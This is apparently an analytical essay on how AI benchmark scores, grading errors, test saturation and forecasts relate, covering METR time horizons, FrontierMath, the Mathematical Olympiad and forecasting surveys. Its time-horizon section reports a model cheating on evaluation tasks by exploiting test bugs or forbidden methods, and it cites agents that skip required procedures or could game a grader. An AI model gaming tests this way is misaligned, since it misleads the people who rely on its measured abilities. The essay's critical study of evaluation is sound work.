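The idle agent's 38% is like the 25% that guessing earns on MMLU, and a reader who knows about it can allow for it. But nobody reading a score of 35% would have suspected that doing nothing could score higher. The 38% doesn't mean that GPT-4o's score was 38 points too high. GPT-4o scored less than the idle agent, so it must have failed some of the impossible requests, and it may have refused others for the right reason.

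The KernelBench figure is better evidence of inflated results. Zhu and colleagues rechecked programs that an AI system had actually written and found that the share that were correct was about 31 percentage points lower than the original tests had indicated.

On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the grader looked for parts of web pages that had since changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the best open agent's score by 28 points. But the 13 broken tasks are 28% of the Chrome tasks, so the score would fall that much only if the agent could have solved all of them.

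The worst case was SWE-Lancer. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on it without solving any of the tasks, but they did not show that any published score was obtained this way.

Benchmark creators can catch some of these errors before release. Turkel and colleagues screened the checks for their 117 Roblox tasks and dropped four tasks. They also confirmed that a human-written solution passed each remaining check. This proves that a task is possible, but it wouldn't have caught the test that required the name "get_annotation", because the original programmer's fix used that name. For six tasks that no model could solve, they therefore also compared each check with the task's wording and found no mismatch.

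Even an accurate check of the final result can miss rules the agent broke along the way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents had broken the required procedure in 27% to 78% of their reported successes. For example, an agent might give a customer the right refund without first verifying the customer's identity.

### Time horizons and cheating

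*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

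A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks faster than a person would, so it may work for less than two hours. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

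*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasts of AI progress now extend this trend.

The trend depends on which attempts count as successes. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. Software and human reviewers look for these attempts, which METR normally marks as failures. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. The model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

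| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and below that of Claude Mythos. This figure may be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating. The figure of over 270 hours includes credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both problems, but it leaves no results for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

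METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it treats all measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable guess about one model, but it can't confirm that the trend has continued, because METR partly assumed this in making the guess.

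### What grading errors mean for the forecasts

Grading errors explain very little of the early surprises. Minerva and Chinchilla only produced text, which a program compared with a fixed answer, so they had no test software to exploit. Answer keys can also contain errors, as Epoch AI later found in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These errors mostly lower a good model's score, because the model gets credit for a wrong answer only if that answer happens to match the key or the model has memorised the key.

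On tests with free-form answers, such as MATH, a grading program may also fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Kydlíček and Gandenberger that assumptions about format had lowered scores by 5.3%. If this happened to Minerva, its true score was above 50.3%, and Hypermind's contestants had underestimated it by more than the results showed.

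Forecasts made since 2025 are more exposed to these problems, because many of them concern coding agents. A 2025 forecasting survey included SWE-bench Verified, where unfair tests meant that a model could score above about 84% only by guessing or remembering hidden requirements. A forecaster who expected 90% could therefore have been right about models' ability but wrong about the score.

For time horizons, the error could be much larger and in the other direction. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success makes its horizon about 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings. That equals 32 months of progress at seven months per doubling, or 18 months at the faster recent pace of four months per doubling. METR's usual rule prevents this error if reviewers catch the cheating, but any cheating they miss makes progress look faster than it is. Older measurements may also include missed cheating, since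 METR was already reporting increasingly clear examples in June 2025.

In November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

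In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that automatic grading also affects which tasks get into a benchmark. Creators need tasks with a clear pass or fail, so they leave out much of the messier work people do in their jobs. Better graders wouldn't solve this. Even when a program correctly establishes that code passes its tests, forecasters need other evidence to tell whether a colleague could use it.

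## How fast tests reach their ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. New benchmarks reach this point much sooner after release than old ones did. AI may be improving faster, or the newer tests may be easier than they look. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attribute the trend partly to faster computers and better algorithms, but they also think that unintended clues made language tests "artificially easy".

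### From decades to months

Kiela and colleagues plotted the best scores on popular benchmarks over time. They write that models once took decades to match people on a test, but only a few years on newer ones. Models beat GLUE quickly, although its creators had written that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods".

The times vary between accounts. *Dynatask* (2022) gives several years for three older datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone conversations) and ImageNet. It gives about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and GLUE's harder successor, SuperGLUE. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that models outperformed people on SuperGLUE within eighteen months.

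Kiela and colleagues' graph also hides how well models did at the start. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches people:

rescaled score = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first models score 80% on one and 20% on the other. A 10-point gain on each would move the first test from −1 to 0 on the graph, but the second only from −1 to −0.86. Progress on the first test would look much faster.

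Famous benchmarks may not be typical. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. They kept the 1,079 score curves that had at least five successive record scores over at least a year, and used a program to group them by shape. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat for a long time and then jumped suddenly.

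A curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest, and its shape doesn't show which. Ott and colleagues estimate that the website had only about a third of all record-setting results. By requiring five records, they also left out any test that models solved in two or three jumps, so they may have missed some of the fastest cases.

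They conclude that progress on benchmarks is unpredictable and prone to bursts, such as Minerva's jump on MATH after more than a year without a new record.

Scores on some recent tests have risen quickly even though they started low. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose within 15 months from 33%, close to what guessing would achieve, to 70%, an expert level. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take these figures from the International AI Safety Report of 2025.

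### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians. Nearly all the problems are unpublished. The hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, including two public ones. A specialist may need days to solve a Tier 4 problem. Models can run Python code while they work, and they submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. Grading doesn't require checking a proof, and models are unlikely to guess the right answer.

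In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 3 of the 48 private problems, or 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Most leading models scored 0%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. By May the record was 48%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model of that name had scored 98% (97.6% before rounding).

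The scores from May and September come from different versions of the test. In between, Epoch AI reviewed the problems with the help of AI and found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Two of these are public, and the score of 97.6% matches solving 40 of the other 41.

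The correction makes the final jump look larger than it was. If all 19 faulty problems were private and impossible to pass, the highest possible score on the old version was 29 out of 48, or 60%. A model that scored 48% by solving 23 problems would have solved 79% of the sound ones. The rise from May to September would then be about 18 points instead of 50. Models may have passed some of the faulty problems, so the real improvement was probably between those two figures.

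The errors may also have misled Epoch AI about how much of the test was solvable. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined many attempts at the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier and larger part of FrontierMath. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and further attempts added few. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so only about 57% had been free of errors. The two percentages may match partly by coincidence, but faulty problems could account for much of the apparent limit.

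In November 2025, Epoch AI also let models use ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It retested a selection of recent models, but scores from July 2025 aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

Some solutions bypassed the mathematics the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. The mathematician Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. But after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. These cases are too few to show how common shortcuts were.

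### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without its permission. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but named OpenAI as the sponsor only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was the sponsor.

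The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept this agreement, but they can compare its models' scores on the problems it had with their scores on the problems it didn't. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20.

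| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

If access had helped, the models should have done better on the 28 problems, but they did worse. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". But the problems Epoch AI held back may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest, a difference Epoch AI doesn't consider statistically significant.

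Astra's result is stronger evidence because it missed only one private problem, so it missed at most one of those held back. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, but its Claude Fable 5 also scored 87.8% (36 of 41) in an OpenAI table that Vellum, an AI software company, reprinted. Leaked solutions may have added a few points to some OpenAI scores, but they can't explain most of the rise.

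### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how well 60 text benchmarks still separate the best language models. They took the scores of the first and fifth models on each benchmark's leaderboard, written as fractions s₁ and s₅, and the number of questions, n. They then calculated

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

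saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is a standard error, an estimate of how much the gap between the two models could vary by chance. R is the size of the gap relative to this noise. The index ranges from near 1, when the gap is small compared with the noise, to near 0, when the gap is large.

Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%. On a test with 400 questions, SE is 0.103, R is 0.39 and the index is about 0.86. With 10,000 questions, SE is 0.046, R is 0.87 and the index is about 0.47. Each model has mastered the material equally well in both cases, but the larger test measures the gap between the models more precisely.

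Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. They do this so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results, but it makes tests look more saturated than the usual formula would. With n, the index would be about 0.05 for the test with 400 questions and practically zero for the one with 10,000. When they tried n, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category on their five-category scale from very low to very high saturation.

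A high index also doesn't mean that models have nearly solved the test. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, a regularly updated test, the top models scored only about 79%, but their scores were so close together that the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also requires scores near the ceiling, but they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always meets that requirement.

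By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because the formula includes the number of questions. The effect of age is modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own.

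The study also compared benchmarks of different ages at roughly the same time rather than measuring how long each took to saturate, so it can't show whether newer tests saturate sooner. It may also understate the age trend, because the researchers excluded tests without current leaderboards. That could have left out old tests that developers abandoned after models solved them.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice tests and tests with open-ended answers. If guessing among listed options were a major cause of saturation, the multiple-choice tests should be more saturated. Benchmarks with known faults, such as leaked questions or wrong answer keys, were more saturated than others, but they were also about 21 months older on average, so age may explain the difference.

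### Public and private tests

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, and concluded that hiding the questions does not prevent saturation. Four private tests are far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among private tests would run from about 7% to 93%. Even if none were saturated, the true share could still be half, because a random sample of four would then include no saturated tests about 6% of the time (0.5^4).

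A larger sample wouldn't settle whether leaks raise scores, either. If a leak raised the top five models' scores by the same amount, the gaps between them would stay the same and the index would barely change. The study does support the weaker claim that private tests can saturate too. Tier 4, whose problems were almost all private, is a clear example.

### Why short lifetimes are ambiguous

The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index helps to show why a test might saturate quickly. With a slope of 1, a model scores about 95% when its capability is 3 units above the test's difficulty, D. If the best model has capability C₀ at the test's release, and capability then rises by v units a year, the time until the best score reaches 95% is

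T = (D + 3 − C₀) / v

Suppose a test is 4 units harder than the best model's capability, and capability rises by 2 units a year. The test will last 3.5 years. Each of these changes would halve that to 21 months:

- Capability rises by 4 units a year instead of 2.
- A shortcut makes the test only 0.5 units harder than the best model's capability, although it looks 4 units harder.
- The creators release the same test later, when the best model is only 0.5 units below its difficulty.

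Faster progress, an easy test and a late release can therefore all produce the same short lifetime. The score at release helps identify a late release. In this example, the best model would start at 38% if the test were 0.5 units above its capability, but at 2% if the test were 4 units above. Models should also score high on an easy test at release, unless its weakness helps only later models, for instance because the questions leak after release or because only stronger models can use a clue.

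Test creators have some control over the starting score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and calls a test on which they score 80% "already dead". But tests far above the models' level become harder to write as models approach expert level. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that the writers must work near the limit of human ability. Test lifetimes could therefore shrink even if AI progress didn't speed up.

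One way to avoid this is to use questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 unsolved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3%, which is very low for a model that had almost completed Tier 4, but the benchmark includes only problems that were still open in August 2026.

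We can rule out late release as the reason one test saturated faster than another by comparing tests that began with similar scores. The best early scores were 6.9% on MATH and 6.3% on Tier 4. Models took about four years to reach 99% on a sample of MATH, but only 14 months to reach 97.6% on Tier 4. Leaks can't explain most of the rise on Tier 4, because Astra also solved the problems that OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI's corrections explain part of the rise, since faulty problems may have kept scores on the old version below about 60%.

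Faster progress in mathematics is probably the main reason for the rest, though this is only one pair of tests. Tier 4's problems may also be more similar in difficulty than MATH's. If so, once models could solve some of them, they would soon solve most of the others, and scores would rise quickly even at an ordinary rate of progress.

Late release can't explain why Hypermind's contestants were surprised, because they could see the starting scores. Faster progress and hidden weaknesses in a test would both shorten its lifetime, so the evidence from fresh copies and altered questions is a better guide to which explanation is right.

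## Forecasts of events with no test to exploit

A model can score higher on a benchmark if the questions have leaked, but leaked questions won't help it solve an open problem or get customers to renew their subscriptions. If forecasters were wrong because the tests were easy, they should have done better on events with no fixed set of questions to leak or exploit. If they underestimated AI itself, they should have been wrong about both kinds of event.

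The comparison is always imperfect. An exam with new questions every year rules out leaked questions, but models can still be trained on similar ones. A company's revenue involves no test questions, but it depends on much more than what the company's models can do.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day to solve them. Human experts mark each proof out of 7, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, which in most years takes full marks on five of the six problems. The main ways to inflate a benchmark score don't work here because the problems are new, there are no answer options to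 choose from, and people read every proof.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. For the results on the tournament's three language benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 12% and domain experts about 30%. Both groups were more surprised by the Olympiad result than by the benchmark results, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the benchmarks were easier than they looked. But this is a single event, and it isn't independent of the benchmarks, because a model that is better at mathematics will do better on both the MATH benchmark and the Olympiad.

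In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems came close to gold, solving four problems and scoring 28 points, enough for silver. But experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Google's language model Gemini scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, working from the ordinary problem statements and within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. They checked only the proofs, so the account of how the model produced them is Google's own.

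OpenAI announced the same score on the same five problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Wei had been one of the surprised forecasters. In 2021 Steinhardt, then his PhD supervisor, had him predict AI progress in mathematics. Wei recalls in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that he expected 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

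Both gold-level models were experimental. When Balunovic and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models, all of them scored below 40%.

### Bets on a gold medal

Two well-known writers on AI risk staked their reputations on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave it an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They measured the stakes in bits of evidence. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, a gold medal would favour him by log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, which doubles the odds that his view was the better one. If no AI won gold, that would favour Christiano by only log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits. Christiano later conceded the bet.

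He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and none did. Under a rule he had set in advance, the hardest problem was problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof, one of Google's systems, solved problem 6 but failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, and none of the AI systems solved it.

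Some people with an interest in AI thought a gold medal was about as likely as not. A trader on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, reported betting the price down from 58% to 40% soon after the question opened. The market was new and had few traders, so its price is a poor guide to informed opinion. Christiano also suspected that his view was the less popular one among people who worked in deep learning.

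### A lucky set of problems

The difficulty of the 2025 Olympiad problems suited the models. A US team coach who rates Olympiad problems gave the first five ratings between 5 and 25 and rated the sixth 50, a level he calls "brutal". The models solved the first five and failed the sixth. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

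The models had little chance to show a new ability. Google had announced in May that Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the advance was in reliability, since each model could submit only once and still produced five proofs without gaps.

If the 2025 exam had included the usual two hard problems, the models might have solved only four problems, a result that earns gold in about three years out of ten. The cut-off for gold in 2025 was exactly 35 points, so losing one mark would have left the models with silver and reversed the outcome of Christiano's bet. A silver would have mattered less to the wider question of whether forecasters underestimated AI, because AI systems did much better the following year.

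By the time of the 2025 contest, close observers no longer thought gold unlikely. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, provided Google released its results. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution to any problem. Language models did solve problem 3, but it was much easier than usual that year.

### Perfect scores in 2026

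*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score too, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Of the 666 students who took part, seven got full marks, and 29 points were enough for gold.

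The companies received the problems after the students had finished. RedNote said that the contest's committee organised the marking, and that nobody was allowed to give the model hints, edit its answers or choose among several solutions. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare how much computing power or how many attempts the scores required.

Four more perfect scores are less reliable. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) traces them to Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked the proofs, and an AI marker may miss the same gaps as an AI solver.

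Even so, the official scores make it hard to argue that the 2025 gold was only luck. They also surprised forecasters less than that gold did. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the year's hardest Olympiad problem.

### What a contest leaves open

Developers can still train a model for a test whose problems are new. Google trained its 2025 model on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and added general tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions. Students prepare in much the same way, but no student can read everything. In the discussion under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter guessed that anyone who had read every published Olympiad problem would find a couple on each new exam familiar enough to solve without much creativity. Others replied that the best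 contestants already come close to this. The bettor suggested a contest to find the existing problems most similar to those on the latest exam, which would show how much familiarity could help.

A valid proof can also avoid the skill that the problem's author meant to test. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024 by repeatedly applying the given property in a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers resembles AlphaProof's. Language models often turn geometry problems into pages of algebra, which would take most students too long. One of Christiano's commenters, a former juror for another olympiad, pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 were open to mechanical methods or otherwise easy. A specialised program could have scored 35 points that year without being close to solving the remaining one.

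Research differs from contests. A former member of South Korea's team noted in the discussion of the $500 bet that Olympiad problems have solutions of about a page and that contestants know a solution exists. In a recent study mentioned by Asharq Al-Awsat, every model scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. The Olympiad result is therefore strong evidence against leaks and giveaway clues as the main reason the forecasters were surprised, but much weaker evidence against the explanation that the models' skills are narrow.

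### Problems without known answers

The unsolved problems in FrontierMath Erdős are a stronger test than a new exam, because nobody knew the answers, so they couldn't have leaked. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A model could still get help from an overlooked paper, as GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did on Tier 4, but it would have to recognise that the paper was relevant.

The score is low partly because the set leaves out problems that AI had already solved. The Planned Obsolescence author reports that in the couple of months before mid-August 2026, AI agents found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. That list is biased in the other direction because it leaves out failed attempts. Together, the score and the list suggest that models can sometimes do new mathematics but fail on most of the open problems people give them.

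This too came sooner than at least one attentive forecaster expected. In January, the forecaster gave a 20% chance that during 2026 AI would write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, the forecaster thought the mathematics had reached that standard "in spirit", although readers doubted that AI agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves.

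### A bet on pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly within three years. Image generators then tended to mix up which object belonged where. Alexander wrote five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He would win if, for three of the five prompts, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten tries.

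Three months later Alexander declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected that some details were wrong, and he agreed to wait for the deadline. In 2025 the agreed judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, ruled that Alexander had won.

The terms were generous. A model that drew each scene correctly only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of getting at least one correct picture in ten tries (1 − 0.8^10), and a 99% chance of winning the bet. The five prompts had also been public for three years, so the bet was in effect a very small benchmark. It is still decent evidence of progress, because developers had little reason to train a model on five odd prompts from a blog. The dispute also shows a weakness of events without an answer key, since someone has to decide whether they have happened.

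### Benchmarks and revenue in one survey

Different questions in one survey make a better comparison, because the same people answered them at the same time. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for predictions about the end of 2025. They were mostly optimistic about AI's abilities. Epoch AI reports that half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the survey's median forecasts.

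| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
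| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were close on most benchmarks but expected only about half of the actual revenue. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue.

Easy tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the largest underestimate, in relative terms, involved no test. But the benchmark forecasts were close partly because of when the survey ran. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. After three years of surprises, respondents may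 also have learned to allow for inflated scores.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which forecasters predicted a higher score than models achieved. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But models may have memorized some of those solutions during training.

Questions about risk were harder to settle. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats as "high". Epoch AI counts this as having happened, but AI Digest had said earlier that it couldn't resolve the question because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

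### Does revenue measure ability?

Part of the revenue miss came from old data. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the $14.4 billion miss. The survey also gave an outdated Cybench score of 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

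The remaining gap is still large, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during 2025. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI may be "an even bigger deal than we thought". Revenue has one clear advantage over a benchmark. Customers can stop paying for a product they find useless, so a model that had only memorised test answers would struggle to keep them.

But revenue can rise without any change in ability. A company can sell the same model to more people, raise its prices or advertise more. Businesses may also buy AI tools because their competitors have them, before they know whether the tools help. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a burst of new subscriptions raises it quickly. A moderate improvement can also increase sales a lot if it makes a product just reliable enough to be worth paying for.

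Forecasters' error on revenue therefore shows that they underestimated demand for AI. Better models are probably one reason for that demand, but the error doesn't show how much the models improved. How much faster people work with AI is a more direct measure of usefulness, and some forecasters overestimated it.

The respondents overestimated public concern about AI, so they did not underestimate everything about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

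### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

An earlier tournament fits the explanation that tests were easier than they looked much better. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell within the range forecasters had predicted. If the forecasters had no bias, results should fall in the upper half of the range about as often as in the lower half.

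He found no bias across all the questions combined. But the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic outcomes, such as the stock market value of technology companies, though this could be chance. The difference between benchmarks and each of the other groups was statistically significant.

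If AI in general had moved faster than expected, one might expect the other measures to beat the forecasts too. Prieto gives reasons to be cautious about this inference. Some of the questions about computing power concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and often don't train AI models. The number of papers over a few months depends heavily on conference deadlines. And most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, too early for AI to have moved the stock market much.

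Computing power and papers are also inputs to AI research, while benchmark scores are meant to measure its results. Researchers could have made more progress than expected from less computing power, for example by finding better training methods. Either easy tests or more efficient research could therefore have produced the tournament's pattern.

The forecasts were also not very good. By Metaculus's scoring rule, they did only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible values, and much worse than the site's average. Prieto found no misses caused by a result published the day before a deadline, as Minerva's nearly was, so bad luck with dates doesn't explain the errors.

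### Driverless cars and the choice of cases

Some famous forecasts about AI in the real world were far too optimistic. In 2016 Ford said that it would have driverless cars in a commercial ride service by 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it stopped backing the company that was developing the technology. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 it had none. Both companies wanted to sell cars and please investors, so these weren't neutral forecasts. Driving also requires more reliability than a benchmark does, because a 2% failure rate is excellent on a mathematics test but far too high for a car's journeys.

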